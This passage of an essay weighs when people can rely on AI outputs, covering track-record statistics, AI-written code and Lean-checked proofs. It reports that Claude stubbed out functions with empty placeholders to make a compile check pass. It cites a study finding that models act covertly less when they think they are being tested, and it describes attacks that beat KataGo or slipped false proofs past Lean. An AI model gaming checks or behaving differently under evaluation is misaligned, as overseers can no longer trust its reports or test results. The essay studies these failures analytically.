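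She also needs to know who selected the record. A swindler can write to 1,024 people about a share price, telling half of them that it will rise next week and half that it will fall. If he drops everyone who received a wrong forecast and does the same each week with those who remain, after ten weeks one person will have seen ten correct forecasts in a row. A developer who tries many versions of a system on the same test and publishes only the best score misleads people in a milder way, perhaps without realising it.

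### When to defer to an AI system

Suppose a system has an honest track record that is better than its user's. The user could follow the system every time or weigh its answers against her own opinion. Lange calls the first policy "AI preemptionism" because the system's output replaces the user's reasons instead of being added to them.

Arithmetic supports this policy. If a doctor gets 80% of yes-or-no diagnoses right, a system gets 95% right, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree in 23 of every 100 cases on average. The system will be right in 19 of those and the doctor in 4. If she overrules the system whenever they disagree, she will still be right 80% of the time, compared with 95% if she always follows it.

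Lange nevertheless rejects preemptionism. Users who see a system succeed repeatedly may assume that it has already considered whatever they know. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained verdict also has no way to notice a mistake. Lange would have her treat the output as one strong reason among others. She would defer by default, except when the question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable human or AI source disagrees, or when she has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

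The last of these can take her above 95%. If a patient mentions that she took a friend's antibiotics last week, and the system never received that information, the doctor has reason to overrule it. But a doctor who simply feels sure can persuade herself that the system missed something, and she cannot look inside it to check. The exceptions will also apply less often as systems improve. If a system is far better than every doctor, there is no comparably reliable human to disagree with it, and its users will less often have relevant information that it lacks.

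Karnatak and colleagues object instead that average accuracy does not justify relying on any particular answer. A source can be right 95% of the time without indicating which answers are wrong. They would require a system to signal the limits of its competence in a way users can act on, let users inspect and contest the basis of its claims, and treat users as people whose own knowledge counts.

Few patients get all of that from a human doctor, so it seems too strict as a condition for relying on anything. But the demand for warnings is reasonable, because a system that marked the doubtful 5% of its answers would be far more useful than an equally accurate one that did not. Users would then rely on the warnings as well as the answers, so they would need to know how often the warnings had been right.

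### Reliable processes with hidden steps

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek gave this kind of reliance a philosophical basis in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They built on reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that says a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People can trust their eyesight, for example, without knowing how the eye works. They applied this idea to computer simulations and called it computational reliabilism. Under this view, a scientist may believe a simulation's result without being able to follow its steps, if the process gives trustworthy results most of the time.

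On this view, Hardwig's chain can end with a reliable process instead of a person who has the evidence. But the scientist still needs reasons to think the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek offered four kinds: tests that the program solves its equations correctly and that the results fit the world, agreement between different models, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Some of these require considerable comprehension. An engineer who simulates a bridge knows the equations even though she cannot follow billions of calculations. But nobody wrote down equations for how a neural network should diagnose pneumonia, so trust in its diagnoses has to rest more on past performance and on comparing its results with the world.

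Scientists sometimes accept opaque methods because they are short of time. Doboszewski and Elder note that a black hole image published in 2025 came from observations made in 2021. They also note that the telescopes, which now observe for about a week a year, may later observe for three months. Researchers with a backlog will find it hard to refuse a faster method just because they cannot understand it.

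In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London defended the use of opaque systems in medicine. Doctors already prescribe some drugs, such as lithium, without an explanation of how they work, and London argued that the explanations they do have are often incomplete or wrong. Because requiring explanations could mean less accurate decisions for patients, he argued that hospitals should instead require rigorous evidence that a system performs a clearly defined task well.

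The history of heart drugs supports him. In the 1980s, doctors knew that patients with certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so prescribing drugs that suppressed those heartbeats seemed sensible. In a trial published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients given one of two such drugs died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but they also increased the risk of death.

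But every system is reliable only on some range of cases, and when the system is opaque, people may not know which differences between cases matter. In the 1990s researchers trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) reports that one program learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. Asthmatic patients in the records had died less often because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment saved many of them. If a hospital had used the prediction to send asthmatic patients home, they would have lost the care that had made the prediction accurate.

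The researchers spotted this because that program consisted of readable rules. A neural network had predicted deaths more accurately, but they decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same thing, and similar things that nobody could see. London could reply that the researchers had tested the wrong task. The records showed who died under the usual care, whereas the hospitals wanted to know who could safely go home. A trial of the network in hospitals would probably have exposed the error. That seems right, although some asthmatic patients might have died before anyone noticed.

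### What a clean record proves

Statisticians can use a system's failure-free record to put an upper bound on its failure rate. Suppose the system has worked n times without a failure, and that the trials are independent and each has the same probability p of failing. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. If p were any higher, a record with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

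After 300 trials without a failure, therefore, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. A system with that rate has about a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 trials, and would fail about 100 times in 10,000 later uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the 300 trials alone are not enough to establish that.

Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. At one trial a minute, running continuously, that would take nearly six years. A program that drafts invitations doesn't need that much assurance, but software that flies aeroplanes needs more. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA discussed this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). The usual target for a catastrophic failure is less than one in a billion hours of flight. By the 3/n rule, a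 single test machine would have to run without failure for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, to show that the software meets this target.

Airliners are safe because engineers do more than run trials. They know how the parts fail, install backups that fail in different ways, and examine critical software line by line. Understanding the machine lets them be more confident than trials alone would allow. Someone who has only the track record of an opaque system can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that its failure rate is below about 3/n after n trials without a failure.

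### Why a record can prove less than it seems to

Even 3/n may be too optimistic, because it assumes the trials are independent. Suppose a hospital tests a system on 300 scans, ten from each of 30 patients. If the system reads one scan of a patient correctly, it will probably read the other nine correctly too. The hospital then has closer to 30 independent trials than 300, and the bound rises from 1% to almost 10%. Failures in use can be linked in the same way when many hospitals rely on one system.

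The calculation also assumes that later cases resemble the trials, so distribution shift can make it wrong. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) examined a program that hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer had reported that, given a random patient with sepsis and a random patient without it, the program would rate the first as the greater risk 76 to 83% of the time. Among some 27,000 patients at the University of Michigan, it did so only 63% of the time, and it missed two-thirds of those who had sepsis. Part of the difference may come from different definitions of sepsis, but a hospital that relied on the developer's figure would still have been badly misled.

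Users can also learn where a system tends to go wrong and check those cases themselves, but this knowledge may no longer hold after an update. Joshua Hatherley calls it "update opacity" when even experts cannot say why a new version answers the same input differently. An update could raise average accuracy and still do harm if it moved the errors to cases that users had stopped checking.

In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) propose that developers set thresholds beforehand for which changes matter to each group of users, and report the changes that meet them. They do not propose stopping updates, because an unchanged system gets worse as the world around it changes, or announcing every change, because nobody would read the notices. The European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, but Ferrario and Hatherley point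 out that many permitted changes are not substantial enough to require one and still affect how far users should rely on the output.

A cautious user would restart the count of error-free trials after each update. If a new version came out every three months, she would need to record more than 30,000 trials a day to reach three million before the next update. A popular system is used far more often than that, but hardly anyone records whether each answer was right.

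### Opponents who look for failures

Even a very good record on the cases that happen to come up may be a poor guide to how a system will do against an opponent who can choose the cases. The standard example comes from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, a Go program that was already stronger than any human. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

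Human amateurs could beat the attacker at Go, but it had found a weakness in KataGo. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not respond until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a team member and strong amateur player, learned the method and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring. Later programs may do better. KataGo's many victories had been good evidence of how it would perform against people who played in the usual way, but almost no evidence of how it would perform against an opponent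 who searched for a weakness. A bank's automatic fraud detector faces such opponents from the first day, and they can keep trying until they find a weakness.

### Systems that can tell when they are being tested

Volkswagen sold diesel cars for several years with software that recognised the official emissions test, partly from the position of the steering wheel. The software switched the pollution controls fully on for the test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The cars would have passed the official test however many times inspectors repeated it. Researchers uncovered the problem by measuring the exhaust during ordinary driving.

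Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but an AI system might behave differently under test without anyone planning it. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues looked for this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. They checked whether a model's written reasoning showed awareness that it might be in an evaluation. In an experimental training run, this evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. They also found evidence that it affected behaviour, since models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being evaluated.

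The percentages come from one training run and count only awareness that the model put into words, so the true level could be higher. Suppose a system recognised the test in 60 of 300 clean trials. If testers knew which 60, they could discard them and keep 240, which would raise the bound only from 1% to 1.25%. But they cannot be sure which trials to discard. Systems might also recognise tests most often where it matters most, since a scene in which a system could easily get away with breaking a rule may look like a test. Testers can make their scenes more realistic or, like the researchers who drove the Volkswagens, observe the system in ordinary use. But results in cryptography show that no efficient test of behaviour can exclude every hidden flaw.

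### The translation of Bun

Software developers already rely on tests for code that nobody has read in full. Bun, a tool for building and running JavaScript programs, has more than 22 million downloads a month. It consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a programming language that leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so had caused crashes and leaks. Another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before a program runs. In May 2026, Bun's creator had Anthropic's model Claude translate the whole program into Rust, which took 11 days with one engineer supervising. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he was describing his employer's product.

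At the busiest times, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, two more copies saw only the change and were told to find its faults. Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and compared much of the new code with the old himself. But the translation added more than a million lines, and reading them all, even at one line a second without sleep, would have taken longer than the translation did.

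Sumner relied above all on Bun's existing tests. They were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. On one Linux system, there were 60,624 tests, which made about 1.39 million checks. He didn't skip or delete any of them, and he merged the new code into the main version once every test had passed on all six kinds of machine that Bun supports.

The tests had to be demanding. At one stage Sumner asked for all the components to compile, meaning that the computer could turn them into a program without reporting errors. Claude replaced some of the troublesome functions with empty placeholders, which compile but do nothing. Sumner noticed and changed the instructions, but a supervisor who looked only at the number of remaining errors would have thought the work was going well.

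By July, users and developers had found 19 faults that the translation had introduced, and the team had fixed them all. One involved a line of code that performed a check and also did some necessary work. The Rust command that looked equivalent runs only in the version developers use for testing, so the work was no longer done in the version for ordinary users. Another fault came from a temporary number that Claude had put in and nobody had replaced. It lowered the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, which was too few for some real projects.

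Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which was produced by an AI system, counted 13,365 "unsafe" blocks a week after the merge. Rust does not enforce all of its memory rules in these blocks, so part of the protection that motivated the translation was still missing. The cloud company Prisma tried the new version on its own workload and found that it behaved better than the old one, but said the translated code still needed review in pieces small enough for a person to reason about. The team released the new version to all users in August as Bun 1.4.

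The 1.39 million successful checks do not justify using the 3/n rule to put the failure rate below about two in a million, because developers chose the checks, many of them test the same code, and Claude had kept revising until those particular checks passed. Passing them does not show that the code would pass different checks. The 19 faults were in behaviour that the tests did not cover.

Even so, relying on the tests seems to have worked fairly well. Sumner counts 128 faults in the previous release that the new version had fixed by July. But the conditions were unusually good. The old program showed what the new one should do, the tests had accumulated over years, and the team could try the new version for three months before releasing it. Someone who asks an AI system for a new kind of program has no old version to compare it with, and may have to ask the same system to write the tests.

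### More code than people can review

Programmers normally check one another's work in a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reads before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how this practice changed across 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

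The number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so there were about twice as many per reviewer. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People also reviewed less thoroughly. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a human approved without comment stayed at about half.

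The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a fix than a new feature soon after an AI-authored change. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. The company may also have labelled safer changes as AI-authored more often. And people can undo only the mistakes they notice, so a low rate of reversals is less reassuring when fewer people are reading the code.

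The evidence from public projects is more mixed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of nearly 34,000 pull requests that AI agents wrote for popular projects, though maintainers may have read some of them without commenting. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI and found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often than others, by a median of 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may depend more on who submits the changes than on whether AI wrote them.

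At the company, AI tools took over much of the code review that people no longer did. These tools can catch real errors, as the copies of Claude did for Bun, and they do not get tired. But if a reviewing tool misses the same kinds of errors as the system that wrote the code, it will tend to approve that system's mistakes. A manager can measure how serious this problem is by having people carefully read a random sample of the approved changes and count the errors the tools missed.

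## Answers that can be checked without being understood

Some answers are so easy to check that nobody needs to judge their source. A manager who has people reread a sample of approved code, by contrast, is still judging the tools that approved it. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave a talk in New York and, according to a well-known story, did not speak. On one side of the blackboard he worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1, or 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. On the other side he multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 and got the same number. Mathematicians had known since 1876 that the number was not prime, but they had not known its factors. Cole reportedly said that finding them had taken him three years of Sundays.

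Anyone there could confirm the factors by multiplying them, without knowing how Cole had found them. The factors would have been just as convincing if they had come from a swindler or from an AI system whose workings nobody could follow.

### When checking is easier than finding

Cole's two factors are a certificate, extra information that makes an answer quick to check. Computer scientists use certificates to define NP, a class of yes-or-no problems. A problem is in NP if every case where the answer is yes has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and no certificate passes the check when the answer is no. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube.

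The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can answer from scratch within a limit of that kind. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer.

A certificate that proves a solution exists may not prove that it is the best one. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) gives the example of a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, which Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. It was 855,597 units long on a mathematical map. Anyone with the data could confirm that it visited each place once and add up the distances, which proved that a trip of that length existed but not that it was the shortest. By June researchers had shown that no trip could be shorter than 855,528 units, and in May 2004 they showed that Helsgaun's was the shortest. The computing would have taken a single machine about 85 years.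 A driver could have used the route in the meantime, knowing from June 2003 that it was at most 69 units longer than the shortest one. The article recommends that people who buy planning software ask for a similar bound on how far each plan could be from the best.

If P and NP were the same class, finding an answer to a problem in NP would never be much harder than checking one. Most computer scientists believe the classes differ, partly because decades of work have produced no fast method for the hardest problems in NP. As of early December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the question as open.

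John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, warns against concluding from NP that checking is generally easier than finding. NP contains only problems whose answers are quick to check, so checking is easy there by definition. Outside NP, checking can be harder than finding. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Many practical questions also have no written specification, an exact statement of what the answer should achieve. Someone who asks an AI system how to improve a school, for example, has no such statement to check the answer against.

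### How a proof assistant works

Mathematics has gone furthest in making difficult answers checkable, because a proof can serve as a certificate for a theorem. Proofs in journals are hard for a computer to check because mathematicians leave out steps that other experts can fill in. A proof assistant is software that checks a proof written in a formal language with every step included. The results described below use a proof assistant called Lean. Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to verify that software would work as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

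Lean treats proofs as programs, an idea that *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) traces to the logicians Haskell Curry and William Howard. In ordinary programming, a type specifies what kind of thing a value is, such as a whole number or a piece of text. If a program declared to return a number returns text instead, the computer can reject it without running it. In Lean, each mathematical statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a program that produces something of that type. For example, a proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a program that receives a proof of A and a proof of B and returns them in the opposite order. Lean checks the proof by confirming that the program returns something of the declared type.

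People and AI systems usually write a Lean proof as a series of short commands that tell Lean, for instance, to simplify an expression or treat several cases separately. Lean turns these commands into one complete program, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks it against fixed rules. The kernel should reject any step that breaks the rules, no matter how complicated or unreliable the software that suggested it. Authors can leave gaps in a proof, marked with the word "sorry", or add their own assumptions, but Lean can list the gaps and assumptions on which a finished proof depends.

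A proof also covers more cases than any set of tests can, even one as large as Bun's. A theorem about all whole numbers holds for every one of them, so nobody has to estimate how often it will fail on untested numbers.

### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had to decide whether to accept computer proofs long before AI systems wrote any. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer. They showed that every map must contain at least one of more than 1,800 arrangements of regions. They also showed that none of these could appear in the smallest map that needed a fifth colour, so no such map could exist. Checking the arrangements took more than a thousand hours of computing, and nobody could repeat it by hand. *Notes on Generative AI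 for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the long debate over whether an argument that no human can check in full counts as a proof.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the four-color theorem would mean changing what counts as a proof. No mathematician had checked the whole argument by hand, or could. People who believed it had to trust that a computer had run correctly, and they based that trust on experience, much as physicists do when they trust an instrument.

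Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, finished a version of the proof in the proof assistant Coq in 2005 and published an account of it in 2008. This version covered both the reasoning people had done by hand and the cases the computer had checked. Tymoczko's objection still applied, since nobody could survey this version either. But readers could now rely on Coq's small kernel, which also checked many unrelated proofs, instead of programs written for this one theorem.

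Nobody has yet found the kind of proof Tymoczko would have preferred. In interviews described in HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, the mathematician Terence Tao cites the four-colour theorem as a solved problem that still has no conceptually clear proof. The 200-terabyte proof for the Pythagorean triples problem isn't conceptually clear either.

### The results of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered since the 1930s whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. The proof concludes that it can, in a version of the problem where a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI released both a written paper and a Lean proof.

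On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, mostly the work of an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems to try, and claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which the paper describes as normal for work at the frontier of mathematics.

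Other sources count the certificates differently. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) mentions 162 machine-verified papers, while Information Age (2026) reports OpenAI's claim to have formalised 300 of the main results. The figures may refer to different dates, or one may count papers and the other results. By any of these counts, a large share of the release had no certificate in October, and readers who wanted to check that share had to read the manuscripts. In the Information Age article, the mathematician Melissa Lee recalls a senior colleague who tried to read one on a favourite problem of his and told her that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin. Another manuscript, about whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other results from the release that nobody had confirmed.

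OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a problem in NP where the input is a list of conditions, each involving up to three switches, and the task is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies them all. With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings to try. Under the hypothesis, the worst-case time for any method must still grow exponentially, at least as fast as 2 to the power δn for some fixed δ greater than zero. A method whose time grew like 2 to the power √n would refute it. With 100 switches, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, while 2 to the power √n is only 1,024. OpenAI's algorithm has a different bound from this example, and it may not make any large problem easy in practice. It is also too slow to show that P equals NP.

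According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's model found the proof against the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October, and the company checked it in Lean the next day. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who formulated the hypothesis, are organising an independent examination with Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They have said nobody should treat their involvement as certification. The examination was still under way in early December. Anthropic announced its own algorithm in October, and Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted another argument against the hypothesis on 25 November. The hypothesis now looks very likely to be false, although the specialists who know it best have not said so.

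Another of the October results concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Clay Institute offers a million dollars to anyone who shows that the theory has a sound mathematical basis and a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed only the first part. It gave its 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who withheld it while they checked the claim. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee said it was satisfied on 10 November and published about a million lines of Lean code. The committee still withheld the written proof, which its members did not claim to understand fully.

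The written proof is now public. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee's statement of 25 November, announced that its members were releasing all the remaining material after controversy over the delay. They marked each newly released item as unassessed.

In the most extreme case, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He published no written proof, only about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, jointly certified the result. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the verifiers confirmed that all 175,187 files compiled, that the theorem matched the original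 hypothesis, and that the proof used no additional unproved assumptions. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award its prize, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

A Lean certificate establishes that a formal statement follows from certain axioms, if the checker works. Anyone who relies on it still has to ask whether the formal statement captures what people meant, whether the written proof matches the formal one, and whether the checker and its axioms are sound.

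### Whether the formal statement says what people meant

Lean's natural numbers do not include negative numbers, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers. Someone who did not know this could prove a theorem about a formula that contains a subtraction and misread what she had proved. A definition can also be so strict that nothing satisfies it. Any statement about all the things it defines is then true, but only because there are none.

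DeMillo and Lipton show how hard it can be to write a correct definition, even without a computer. In the 1750s Leonhard Euler argued that for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a solid picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 4. Euler had not meant to include such shapes, but he lacked the concepts to exclude them, and mathematicians spent about a century working out what the theorem should cover. Similarly, an AI system that gets a definition slightly wrong can produce a valid proof of a different theorem from the one intended.

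How serious this is depends largely on how much of the statement is new. One of OpenAI's October results is that the zeta function, the function in the Riemann hypothesis, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out. The paper is 199 pages long, but its formal statement is nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function already in Mathlib, so Leech and colleagues see little room for cheating. Alpöge's proof was vastly longer, but Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that he had proved that statement.

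Yang–Mills theory had no such standard definition to compare with. The committee called OpenAI's first formal theorem "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Douglas and colleagues had to write stronger tests, which OpenAI's submission then passed. The kernel could not have found this problem, because the original theorem was valid.

Passing the stronger tests did not end the argument. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University quotes the official description of the prize problem, which excludes proofs of "weak existence" unless they also establish properties of the theory. Such a proof shows that a series of approximations has some limit, but does not show enough about the limit's properties. Woit says that OpenAI produced exactly this kind of proof and so has not solved half of the prize problem. The committee can reply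 that it checked whether the construction gives Yang–Mills theory, not whether it earns the prize. The physicist Edward Witten, who co-wrote the description, called the proof a "very important milestone". They disagree about which question the theorem answers, so further checking of the proof would not settle the matter.

A certificate therefore lets people rely on an answer they don't understand, provided somebody understands the question. For the zeta function, this means reading nine lines and knowing the definitions behind them. Understanding the question would be much harder if an AI system proposed a theorem in concepts it had introduced itself, because people would have no familiar statement to compare it with.

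### Whether the written proof matches the formal one

When a company publishes a written proof together with a Lean proof, Lean may not have checked the written one, although readers naturally assume it has. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show why in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. They start with the simple theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The theorem is true, but they gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of it and asked for a Lean version.

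The wrong proof relies on the factorisation p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² and on both factors being non-negative for the values of x in question. Multiplying out the right-hand side gives x³ + x² − x − 1, which is a different polynomial. At x = 0, for example, p(x) is 1 but this factorisation gives −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The square (x − 1)² is never negative, and x + 1 is non-negative when x is at least −1, so the product is non-negative for those values of x.

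ChatGPT returned a Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted it. This proved the theorem, but the written argument was still wrong. A reader who saw that argument beside the Lean proof might conclude that Lean had confirmed the false factorisation.

An AI system that translates a written proof into Lean may produce a different proof, because it uses the written one as a guide and revises its code until Lean accepts it. Lean checks that the code proves the theorem, not that it follows the written argument. If the written argument contains an error, the system can succeed only by departing from it, but it may also depart from a correct argument. Given a valid proof about symmetric matrices, ChatGPT left out one of the main steps and proved the theorem in a different way.

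The team found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One step requires undoing a kind of differentiation, which turns a function F into another function, N⁻¹F. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest size reached by F or any of its derivatives up to order m. The paper claims a bound that uses four extra derivatives of F:

‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

The closest theorem in the Lean code gives a bound with five:

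‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Cₘ and Kₘ are constants that do not depend on F. The Lean bound is weaker because it requires information about one more derivative. Both arguments break the function into waves of different frequencies and add up their contributions, which shrink like the inverse cube of the frequency in the paper and like the inverse fourth power in the Lean code. Both sums are finite, but the faster decay requires the extra derivative. In a second example, the paper and the code differ in both the bound and the argument for it.

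OpenAI's theorem could still be true. Bastounis and his co-authors say that Lean has not checked the written proof, but they make no claim about whether that proof is correct. Lean accepted the final theorem using the weaker bound, so the theorem does not depend on the stronger one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code represents a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

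The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who uses the paper's four-derivative bound in her own work would be relying on something that neither Lean nor, perhaps, any person has checked. The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has a similar mismatch. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, though still strong enough to refute the hypothesis.

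The team also argues that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than Turing's problem of determining whether a program will stop. If so, no software can translate every mathematical text faithfully. People can still compare a particular lemma with its Lean version. The team did this and found the work delicate and slow. ChatGPT also helped, identifying the extra derivative in under four minutes when they told it which lemma worried them.

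Authors can make it easier for readers to compare the formal statements with the text. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents found the proofs, drafted the text and wrote the Lean code, and the human author checked the main formal definitions and statements. The accompanying files match each numbered statement and proof step to its Lean code, and list where the formal statements differ from the text. Readers still have to trust that the list of differences is complete.

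### Whether the checker is sound

Lean's kernel is small compared with most software, but it still has thousands of lines of code and has had bugs. DeMillo and Lipton describe a series of bugs discovered in 2026, when people set AI agents to work on Lean itself. Some attacks got unverified code and false axioms past the commands that are supposed to reveal them. They also report, citing the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson, that Lean accepted an invalid AI-generated disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. Nanoda, a separately written checker, also missed the error.

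If one such error introduced a contradiction, any statement could be proved. Suppose a library contains both a statement A and its negation, not-A. A implies "A or B" for any statement B. But not-A rules out A, so B must be true. A dishonest or careless author could then prove that 1 = 2, or that any conjecture is both true and false. DeMillo and Lipton worry that as more results depend on shared libraries that nobody reads in full, a hidden flaw could invalidate a large part of formal mathematics.

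The origin of a proof is irrelevant only if the checker is sound, and AI systems make bugs in the checker more dangerous. Mathematicians rarely submit proofs in order to find bugs in Lean. But an AI system that keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it may end up exploiting a bug, because Lean would accept the exploit just as it accepts a valid proof. Similarly, the program that beat KataGo at Go won by finding a weakness that ordinary opponents had not exposed.

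People can reduce the risk by running the same proof through several kernels written in different programming languages, as the verifiers of Alpöge's proof did. Hindustan Times notes that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. The Nanoda case shows that this can still happen, so agreement between checkers is strong evidence but not proof. Agreement between several AI models likewise proves less than it seems to. Developers can also repair a bug and run all the old proofs again. Lean's maintainers certified 17 million lines within a day, so repeating the check takes far less time than having referees reread a long paper.

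DeMillo and Lipton think that none of this removes the need for trust. They cite a 1984 lecture in which Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed that a tool for turning source code into a working program could secretly insert a back door, even when the source code looked clean. To accept a Lean proof, they argue, one must trust the kernel, the tool that built it and the operating system underneath. They also include the language model that wrote the proof, which seems wrong because a sound kernel rejects a bad step whichever model produced it. The other items do require trust, but every proof that Lean checks relies on the same few pieces of software, and many people have a reason to examine them. For a result that several checkers have accepted, a mistake in the formal statement currently seems more likely than a mistake in all the checkers.

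### Using a theorem before anyone understands it

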